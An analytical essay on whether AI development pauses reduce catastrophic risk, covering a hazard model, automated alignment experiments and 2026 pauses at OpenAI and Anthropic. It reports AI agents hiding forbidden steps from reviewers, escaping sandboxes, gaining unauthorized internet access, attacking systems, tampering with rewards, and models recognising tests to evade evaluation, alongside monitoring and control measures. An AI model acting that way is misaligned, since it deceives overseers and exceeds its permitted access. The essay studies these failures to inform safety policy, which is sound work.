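The value of an unprepared pause depends on how much protection a month of safety research produces, and nobody has measured that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, treats this amount as an unknown and works out what follows from different values. Gan mainly asks what a regulator can promise about AI risk, and he says little about preparation. But finished knowledge and the ability to learn quickly enter his formula in different places, so the formula helps show which kind of preparation matters.

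### Hazard and safety knowledge

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that it hasn't happened yet. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the monthly hazards, so 1% a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over that year is 1 − e^(−*H*), or about 11%. This is lower than the sum because the catastrophe can happen only once.

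Part of the hazard, called state hazard, comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and it continues every month. The rest, called step hazard, comes from advancing to a stronger system and depends on how much capability increases. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers both kinds of hazard in the same proportion. If *F* is capability, *h*(*F*) the state hazard and *k*(*F*) the step hazard per unit of capability gained, then:

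hazard per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of capability growth] × e^(−*S*)

*S* is measured by the protection it gives, and each increase of 0.69 halves the hazard. This reduction applies to every later system, so knowledge gained early covers more of the danger than the same knowledge gained late. Gan builds on this in a companion paper about dividing computing power, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

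Each bit of knowledge adds a little protection of this kind. The strong form of the claim about preparation is easier to believe if research is worth nothing until it reaches some threshold.

### The condition for a pause to help

Suppose developers pause for *d* months and then follow the path they would have followed anyway, *d* months late. Three quantities determine the effect.

- *H* is the cumulative hazard still to come if nobody pauses.
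- *w* is the monthly state hazard of the system in use when the pause starts.
- *m* is the learning rate, the amount that research adds to *S* in each month of the pause.

During the pause, the hazard starts at *w* and falls as researchers learn, reaching *w* × e^(−*mu*) after *u* months. Adding this up over the whole pause gives an extra hazard of *w*(1 − e^(−*md*))/*m*.

When development resumes, *S* is higher by *md* than it would have been. This multiplies all the remaining hazard by e^(−*md*), so it removes *H*(1 − e^(−*md*)). The total change in cumulative hazard is the extra hazard minus the hazard removed:

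Δ*H* = −(1 − e^(−*md*)) × (*H* − *w*/*m*)

The first bracket is positive whenever researchers learn anything, so the pause lowers risk only if the second bracket is positive too. That requires *H* to be larger than *w*/*m*, or:

*mH* > *w*

When *m* is small, it is roughly the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes. A month of research therefore reduces the hazard by about *mH*, while waiting for that month adds *w*. If researchers learn nothing, *m* is zero and the pause only adds *wd* to the hazard.

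The condition doesn't depend on the length of the pause. If a short pause lowers risk, a longer one that starts at the same time lowers it more, as long as the learning rate doesn't fall.

### What the formula gives in one scenario

Gan's scenario covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, so *H* is 1.386. Three quarters of the danger comes in roughly the last three months, because stronger AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. At the start, the state hazard is 0.00235 a month, or about a quarter of a percent.

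A pause at the start therefore adds little danger and comes before nearly all of the danger in the model. Suppose the pause lasts 12 months and researchers learn at 0.086 a month, the rate Gan assigns to a lab that spends 5% of its computing power on safety. Then 1 − e^(−*md*) is 0.644, and *H* − *w*/*m* is 1.386 − 0.027, or 1.359. The cumulative hazard falls by the product of these, 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% probability of catastrophe. Other learning rates give very different results.

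| 12-month pause at the start | Learning rate per month | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | n/a | 1.386 | 75% |
| Researchers learn nothing | 0 | 1.414 | 76% |
| Usual learning rate | 0.086 | 0.511 | 40% |
| 2.16 times the usual rate | 0.186 | 0.160 | 15% |

In the last row, a lab moves all its computing power for capability research to safety, raising safety's share from 5% to 55%. Eleven times the computing power makes safety research only about twice as fast, because Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share.

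These inputs are assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The group also guessed that a cap on risk, enforced by independent assessors, would lower the probability to around 40%. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and chose the learning rate that would produce the same 40%.

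The starting risk may also be much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. If the same pause cut hazard in the same proportion, it would lower a 25% risk to about 10% and a 5% risk to about 2%.

The scenario is more useful for seeing how slow unprepared research would have to be for the strong form to hold. At the start, *w*/*H* is 0.0017, so the pause lowers risk as long as researchers learn at more than about 2% of the usual rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, a year's pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by only about three percentage points, which is close to the "almost nothing" of the strong form. At half the usual rate, the reduction is about 20 points. So someone who accepts both the scenario and the strong form has to think that a lack of preparation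 makes research roughly ten times slower over the whole year.

Even the 76% for a pause without learning may be too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that developers resume at the pace they would have had without the pause. In practice they would have more chips by then. Computing power doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, and a lab that used the extra chips to move faster would spend less time with each dangerous system. A 12-month pause at the start would then lower the probability by 4.7 points even if researchers learned nothing. This assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, as people who worry about compute overhang believe, the extra speed could raise the risk instead.

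### Finished knowledge and faster learning

Preparation can raise *S* before the pause begins by giving a lab finished safety methods. It can also raise *m* during the pause by giving the lab trained staff, good tools and reserved computing power. Gan doesn't separate these two effects, but the difference follows from his condition.

Finished safety methods lower every later hazard in the same proportion, including the hazard of waiting. If they halve *H*, they also halve *w*, so *mH* is larger than *w* in the same cases as before. They therefore don't change whether a pause lowers risk, unless they also help researchers learn faster. A higher learning rate raises *mH* without changing *w*, so it can turn a harmful pause into a helpful one.

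This matters most for late pauses, since by then *w* is high and little hazard remains to remove. On Gan's full-speed path, a pause at the usual learning rate lowers risk if it starts before month 15.9. The cutoff is month 14.8 at half that rate and month 16.7 at 2.16 times the rate. A lab that pauses at month 16 would therefore raise risk at the usual rate but lower it at 2.16 times that rate.

Finished knowledge can still raise or lower the gain from a pause. Suppose researchers in Gan's scenario halve the hazard before the pause. The probability of catastrophe without a pause is then 50% instead of 75%. A 12-month pause at the usual learning rate lowers it to about 23%, a gain of 27 points. For an unprepared lab, the same pause lowers it from 75% to 40%, a gain of 35 points. The prepared lab ends up much safer, but the pause helps it less because there was less danger to remove.

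If the cumulative hazard is instead 5, catastrophe is more than 99% likely. If we ignore the small danger during the pause, an unprepared pause lowers the probability to about 83%, a gain of 16 points. If researchers have halved the hazard beforehand, the same pause lowers the probability from about 92% to 59%, a gain of 33 points. When the hazard is very high, removing part of it has less effect because what remains is still likely to cause a catastrophe. Preparation lowers the hazard to a range where a further cut reduces the probability more.

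For a pause of this length and learning rate, the gain is largest when *H* is about 1.6, which means a probability of catastrophe without a pause of about 80%. People who think catastrophe is nearly certain without a pause should expect finished safety work to make the pause more valuable. People with lower estimates should expect it to make the pause less valuable, though the safety work is still worth doing for its own sake.

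Enough preparation could make a pause not worthwhile. On Carlsmith's figures, a year's delay must lower the risk by roughly 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. If preparation had already brought the risk down to 1%, another year at the usual learning rate would lower it by only about 0.6 points. This is the opposite of the strong claim, since here a pause is worthwhile only if preparation has left enough risk to reduce.

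Start-up time lowers the average learning rate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an unprepared team needs five months to get started and a prepared team needs one. Both learn nothing until then and at 0.086 a month afterwards. Applying Gan's formula to the start of his scenario gives these probabilities of catastrophe:

| Length of pause | Unprepared team | Prepared team |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
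| 6 months | 72% | 60% |
| 12 months | 54% | 43% |
| 36 months | 12% | 9% |

The six-month pause yields a gain of 15 points with preparation and less than three without it. In the three-year pause, both teams remove most of the danger. As before, the strong form of the claim holds only for a pause not much longer than the start-up time. The three-year figures depend on researchers learning at the same rate throughout, which is optimistic if they do the easiest work first.

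### When protection has to meet a standard

Gan also considers a fixed standard, under which finished knowledge can be decisive. The regulator sets a ceiling on the monthly hazard, which in his scenario is 0.0492 for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To meet the ceiling, *S* has to reach about 4.05, the natural logarithm of that ratio, which amounts to halving the hazard nearly six times.

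Researchers can learn at most 0.236 a month, with all of the lab's computing power in safety research. At that rate they need 17.2 months to reach 4.05, and in a 12-month pause they can learn only 2.83. If they learn nothing after the pause, they must have learned the other 1.22 before it starts, or the final system will have more than three times the permitted hazard. The lab could have built up the 1.22 in about 14 months at its usual rate of safety research.

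So the strong claim holds for a 12-month pause with a fixed standard and no later learning. Although the unprepared pause fails if the system has to pass a test, the same 2.83 cuts every later hazard by 94%, which is a great deal if partial safety work gives partial protection.

Real standards could have either effect. A regulator that refuses to license a system until it meets the ceiling creates a threshold by law, whatever the underlying danger looks like. Some protections may also have a natural threshold. Security against a capable state might, because locking nine of ten doors doesn't help much if an attacker can find the tenth. But monitoring that catches some misbehaviour plausibly improves gradually.

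A strict standard can also make things worse if research is very weak. Gan models a ceiling that slows a lab just enough to stay below the permitted hazard, while the lab moves its unused research computing power to safety. At half the fitted productivity of research this delays development by 25 months, and at a quarter of it by 52 months. Throughout that time people live with a system close to the limit. At a quarter of the productivity, the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 95%. (This assumes that full-speed development is still 75% dangerous when research is weak. If weaker research makes it more dangerous, as seems likely, the full-speed probability is already about 98% and the ceiling adds less than a point.)

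If a pause lasts until the required evidence exists, poor preparation can add danger as well as delay, because halting work on stronger systems doesn't make the ones already in use safe.

### Learning first and developing afterwards

Safety research can continue after a pause ends, and most of Gan's positive results depend on this. He proposes a policy he calls learn-then-replay, in which a lab puts all its computing power into safety research for a year while capability stands still. The lab then does the same development it would have done at full speed, but 12 months later.

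Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the lab needs only an eighth of it for capability research. A year earlier, it would have needed half. In the strictest version of the policy, the other seven eighths go to safety until the final system is finished. The lab begins with no stored knowledge. At the fitted productivity, *S* reaches 2.83 after the year of learning and about 6.8 by the end of development. The requirement at that point is 4.74, higher than 4.05 because Gan now also counts the step hazard of advancing at full speed. The lab meets the standard easily, and the probability of catastrophe is 2%.

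An unprepared lab can therefore meet the standard in this scenario if most of the new computing power continues to go to safety research after the pause. But customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates that this loses 13% of the value of five years of service, and all of the value in the first two years. It is hard to imagine a company surviving this without help.

If safety research goes back to its usual 5% after the year of learning, *S* reaches only about 4.4 and the lab narrowly fails. Around four months of ordinary safety work before the pause would then make up the difference. So when a lab is already close to the standard, a small amount of finished knowledge can determine whether it passes.

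Another version also meets the standard, with a smaller loss to customers. The lab learns for 7.5 months, then divides its computing power among capability research (21%), safety research (40%) and customers (39%). Customers still lose about half the value of the service in the first two years, but the loss over five years is 4.1%. The probability of catastrophe is 8%, because the policy only just meets the standard.

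These results hold only if research is productive enough. If the deadline allows 12 months of delay, development can take 30 months in total. Reaching 4.05 in that time requires at least 57% of the fitted productivity, even if the lab does only safety research. Below 57%, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The strictest version of learn-then-replay requires 69%. Gan leaves open whether some other policy would work between 57% and 69%.

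His lab starts with no stored safety knowledge, but the same calculation can include some. At half the fitted productivity, 30 months of nothing but safety research would raise *S* by about 3.5, so *S* would have to be at least 0.5 before the pause to reach the standard. A lab doing its usual amount of safety research at that productivity would need about a year to build that up. Preparation is then necessary however well the pause is run. Since nobody knows how productive safety research is, a regulator who wants to guarantee that the standard is met has a good reason to fund some of the research in advance.

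### Later pauses, better research and lost knowledge

Under Gan's basic assumptions, the best time for a 12-month pause is the very start of the takeoff period. A later pause can't reduce the risk already taken before it begins, and it keeps a more dangerous system in use while researchers learn. The AI Futures Project instead wants most of the extra time late in the takeoff, partly because going too fast is more dangerous then.

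Gan tests two changes that could favour waiting. The first is that safety research might become more productive as models improve, an idea he takes from Bostrom's safety windfall. The second is that knowledge might not fully carry over to stronger models, so lessons learned late have less time to go out of date. He compares 12-month pauses in which the lab moves its computing power from capability research to safety.

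| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that carries over | Best month to start | Probability if the pause starts at once | Probability at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both changes happen together, and even then it lowers the probability by three points. Losing half the knowledge is much more harmful, because it raises the probability that remains after an immediate pause from 15% to about 31%.

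Davidson thinks a late pause might do ten times as much good as an early one, and Gan's table doesn't refute this. The early pause in the table already removes 89% of the later hazard, so a more productive pause could remove little more. The comparison changes if safety research today is far less productive than Gan assumes. As an invented example, if a year's pause now would remove only 10% of the later hazard, a later pause at ten times the learning rate would remove about 65% of the hazard still ahead. The case for waiting therefore depends on research being weak now as well as on its getting better.

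Lost knowledge also weakens the case for stockpiling finished methods. In the example with a fixed standard, the lab needed 1.22 before its 12-month pause. If half of what it knew at the end of the pause were lost by the time it built the final system, and the standard still required 4.05, it would need about 5.3 beforehand. Building that up at the lab's usual rate would take about five years, which is hardly feasible. The lab would probably do better to invest in staff who can test the old methods on each new model and replace the ones that fail.

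A monthly ceiling on the hazard can also require a later pause. Gan tries a ceiling of 0.15, about three times as high as the one in his scenario, and assumes that research productivity triples and knowledge loses half its value. A 12-month pause then works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge to protect the final systems, and later ones start after the hazard has exceeded the ceiling. At the original ceiling, no start date works unless the lab also does more safety research after the pause.

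Timing a pause to fall within such a narrow period would take a different kind of preparation. Someone would have to measure the hazard accurately while capability was changing quickly, and the lab would have to be able to stop within weeks. In Gan's model, the regulator has both of these from the start.

### What the model leaves out

Gan represents rivals only by a deadline, which allows no stage of development to be more than 12 months late. The rivals don't react to the pause, steal models or decide to pause as well. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a rival that keeps racing, and some rules that lower the leading country's risk then raise the risk for the world.

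He also assumes that labs obey the rules and that assessors know the hazard. A lab that secretly continued capability research would face step hazard during the pause, and *w* would no longer describe the danger of waiting. Because *w* covers only danger from AI, a pause that passes the test *mH* > *w* can still lead to more deaths than it prevents once ordinary deaths are included.

In the main model, safety research never makes systems more capable. Gan relaxes this assumption in a variation where a fifth of the computing power spent on safety also advances capabilities. A well-timed pause that uses its computing power for safety then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 49 percentage points rather than 55. The ceiling lowers the probability by about 10 points in the main scenario but raises it by 24 in this variation, because the safety research keeps advancing capabilities while the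 lab is supposed to be slowing down.

The model represents all safety research with a single number, which is perhaps its most important simplification for the question of preparation. A lab in the model learns at full speed from the first day, and its progress on interpretability can substitute for progress on security. A real lab might learn a lot about one danger while making no progress on another. If the neglected danger is enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, the total hazard can't fall below the hazard from that danger, however much the lab learns about the rest. A lab that has prepared for only some of the dangers might therefore have a high average learning rate but do little to lower the risk.

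## How fast safety work has become safer systems: experiments and the pauses of 2026

Gan's learning rate is the protection that a month of safety research adds. The closest evidence about it comes from two experiments in which AI agents worked on research projects, and from several short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

### Failures that researchers can already measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten well-known failures in a model's behavior. A model might agree with a user's false belief (sycophancy), lie under pressure, invent claims, hide its uncertainty, show social bias, leak private information or seek power it doesn't need. It might also obey disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), follow instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection) or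 exploit a flaw in how its work is scored (reward hacking).

Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at the score and tried again. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on the tests.

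Each failure had three to five tests. A method's score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and neglecting another. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

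The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, their top method also beat the original model on a test they had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. When agents worked towards only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the agents could repeatedly see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the people couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its advantage was luck. On three of the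 seven, no human idea improved results on every test without damaging the model's abilities, though a few rounds of revision might well have changed that.

The experiment still shows that the search for a fix can take only hours once a good test exists. Other researchers had already built public tests for these failures, and the team had checked the tests carefully before the agents started. A lab preparing for a pause might therefore gain more from building tests than from stockpiling fixes that agents could find in a day or two.

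Most of the models were tiny by frontier standards. In an early trial on a much stronger one, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model came close to the released version's alignment scores with about 2,400 training examples, at least a hundred times fewer than developers of open models have reported using. These scores cover only the ten failures, so the model could still be dangerous in other ways.

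The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, sometimes by hiding a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The researchers found and excluded these runs, but any lab that used such agents during a pause would have to keep doing the same.

### Questions without a ready test

Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

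The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then discarded them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized a study's design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They also ignored explicit instructions, such as the limit on the paper's length.

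Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work they were grading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But a second run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the same failures.

Opus 4.8 ran the main agents in both studies, so the difference in results probably comes more from the task than from the model. Safety research includes both kinds of task. Reducing sycophancy on an existing test is like the first, and learning how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors is like the second. Developers have released stronger models since these experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with some of them.

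Open questions also carry a risk that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls undetected systematic errors. Even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research, its results might look convincing but contain a serious mistake that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then end a pause believing they had solved the problem, which is worse than knowing they hadn't, because they would have no reason to keep looking.

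### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down. The company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and there was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

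Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided for each project whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. That pause lasted two weeks, and longer for the largest run.

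The pause was partial. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). Some safety research stopped because experiments on Astra had to wait until they met the new security standard, but OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to the new systems first.

OpenAI isolated experiments more strictly from the internet and from each other, and extended monitoring that it had previously reserved for its riskiest uses of AI. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems for investigation. For the most serious warnings, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

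OpenAI said it would use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the largest one. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought this kind of pause could guide others. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that she sees pacing as giving a lab "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay.

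The company restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, called Astra the company's most aligned model so far. One test, based on lessons from the July attack, gave models very difficult tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

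These results suggest a large improvement between models, but the pause may have contributed little to it. OpenAI described Astra's alignment as "the culmination of several long-running alignment workstreams", from changes early in training to more careful grading later. Long-running work must have begun before July, so this is some of the best evidence from 2026 that earlier research matters. But OpenAI had also strengthened its alignment training after the attack, and nobody trained a comparison version of Astra without the pause to show how much that helped.

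### OpenAI's September pause

In September OpenAI stopped more of its work. News agencies first linked this pause to summer incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, as Teknisk Ukeblad reported in *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. But OpenAI later said the trigger was a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

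The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It would resume when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it restricted internet access and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. Engineers repaired those flaws, and OpenAI said it found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors detecting them.

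Outsiders had less reason to be confident. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. In late October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

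The second pause began only about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, so its summer work had left gaps. That work may still have helped, as supporters of a series of pauses would expect, because the company started the second pause with stronger isolation and monitoring than it had in July.

### What Anthropic had prepared before its pause

Anthropic's pause also followed incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, in this case during security tests with their usual safeguards off. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models seem to have explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

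The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. (An environment is a set of tasks, with rewards, on which a model trains.) During that time it built a tool to detect attempts to escape or probe a test system, then adapted the tool for training in a way meant to avoid teaching models to evade detection. By 31 August most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review, and others for a better version of the tool.

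Anthropic had done a good deal of similar work before these incidents. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month, because new environments were arriving faster than staff could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated each one only after it had been fixed and had passed a new review.

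In the same month it began a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left training work for a time to help. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. This suggests that even a company that makes security its top priority may need two or three months to redirect its staff, which is longer than a six-week pause.

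But the April work had largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organizations, which is where the incidents happened.

In November Anthropic delayed pretraining for its next model, although there had been no new incident. Amodei said the company had raised the alignment and security standards it required before training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that staff have found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. They are also improving training data and checking whether important new algorithms would make models harder to monitor. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

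This delay is also partial, because smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News. Pretraining is not due to begin until January, so nobody can yet say what the delay has achieved. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, the company loses about as much improvement on those tasks in six weeks without progress as it would have lost in twelve weeks a year earlier, but safety researchers still get only six weeks.

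### Known measures and new research

Most of the work in these pauses applied methods that engineers already understood, such as isolating systems, monitoring models and fixing security flaws. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards it already used for its public products would have prevented the July attack. It had not applied them to its research systems.

A finished method reduces risk only where people use it. The companies took days or weeks to apply known measures more widely, and they could have done much of that work before the incidents without any scientific breakthrough. A lab preparing for a pause may therefore learn more from listing where its safeguards are missing than from counting the methods it has developed.

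The pauses are also some evidence against the strong claim that a pause helps only if safety work was prepared beforehand. Within a few weeks, both companies had safeguards they could use in training. But both already had security engineers, monitoring tools and plenty of computing power, and Anthropic had spent much of the spring on related problems. We don't know what a lab without any of these would have achieved in the same time.

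Anthropic also published research at the end of its pause, in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model tried to escape its test system and attack other computers, interfered with its own rewards, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that cheating in training can lead to much more dangerous behaviour, although another AI system simulated the results of the model's actions.

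The 80 environments came from Anthropic's earlier monitoring and reviews. Without those records, researchers would have had to find or build suitable environments before running the experiment, so in this case preparation helped them learn about a new problem.

Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei for relying on operational excellence and moderate caution to make the risks of AI acceptable. He agrees that practical safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. The pauses of 2026 fit that narrower claim fairly well, since many of the fixes involved better engineering, but they can't show whether the same approach would work for systems much more capable than the people supervising them.

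None of these pauses was a controlled experiment. The companies changed security, monitoring and training at the same time, usually after something had gone wrong, and there was no comparable lab that carried on without a pause. The companies also kept much of their other research going, and rivals gave them a reason to resume quickly. Most of the evidence about the results comes from the companies themselves.

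### How anyone can tell that the next system is safer

A pause meant to make the next system safer succeeds only if someone can tell that the system is safer. One way to organize the evidence is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where accidents can kill people have long used safety cases, but researchers are still debating how to apply them to frontier AI.

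OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. For a training run, such a case might argue that the model can't leave its test system, that monitors would catch it if it did, and that training isn't teaching it to try. Each claim needs its own evidence. A safety case written at the end of August might have claimed that OpenAI's research models couldn't reach the internet without permission, but one of them did in September.

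The model after Astra shows why developers have to repeat this work. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's greater capability against unauthorized behaviour. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had done worse in safety tests.

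So the improvement OpenAI announced on 1 September did not fully carry over to its next model, which supports the worry that safety methods lose some of their effect from one generation to the next. The episode also shows that tests can change a company's decision about a release.

A good test result can also be weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If a model passes 100 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a lab running 1,000 agents on the model at once might have 30 that misbehave. More tests would narrow the range only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

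That condition fails if the model can recognize a test. A model might misbehave in 10% of difficult tasks but recognize 95% of tests and behave perfectly in those. Testers would then see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of cases. A company that had promised to pause until the rate fell below 1% could resume at once, even though the model misbehaved twenty times as often outside tests. Training against a failed test could make this worse by teaching the model to recognize the test instead of changing how it behaves elsewhere.

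Anthropic's incidents involved the opposite mistake. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation, and may have continued to believe this after finding evidence that they were on the real internet. In both cases, the model's behavior depends on what it believes about its situation, so testers need to know what it believed as well as whether it behaved well.

Anthropic is trying to find out how far the models knew that the systems were real. It is rerunning the models with small changes to their surroundings and using interpretability methods to examine their internal state. At the end of August, a month after disclosing the first incidents, it still couldn't say, even with full access to its own models. It had already introduced new safeguards by then, which suggests that containing a problem can be much quicker than understanding it.

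People can also misread warnings from tests that work. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A standard for resuming therefore has to specify who may overrule a warning and what evidence they need.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree not to pass a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they would be.

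Exame points out that labs use different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and that later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing this measure. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. Even with a perfect measure of capability, labs would know only when to stop. To decide when to resume, they would also have to agree on what better monitoring must achieve. Researchers would still have to develop one of his examples of better monitoring, an alternative to reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

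## Pauses among actors who are unequally prepared

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused in 2026 while rivals kept working. A developer "burns a lead," in Carlsmith's term, when it slows down alone and spends its lead on safety without falling behind. It needs nobody's agreement to do this, but if it is six months ahead, it has at most six months to spend. Carlsmith adds that leads may be short because everyone is racing, including developers who want a lead to burn.

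A developer can also drop out of the race, stopping even if rivals overtake it. It could then put more of its resources into safety research that others can use, but the companies still racing would be as dangerous as before.

### How long a lead lasts

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if frontier development in the US halted. Chinese companies make much of their progress by distillation (training their models on the outputs of stronger ones) and by using algorithms discovered in America, so a halt would leave them with less to copy.

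The group expects a US slowdown that China doesn't match to gain a year or so at most, but thinks a year would be enough to reduce the risk substantially if the United States used it wisely. If China was about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again. An international agreement could last for years and perhaps decades.

Theft could end a lead much sooner. The group says that US companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China might steal superhuman systems right after an American company builds them. If companies used a pause to improve security, they could therefore have a larger lead later, when it matters more.

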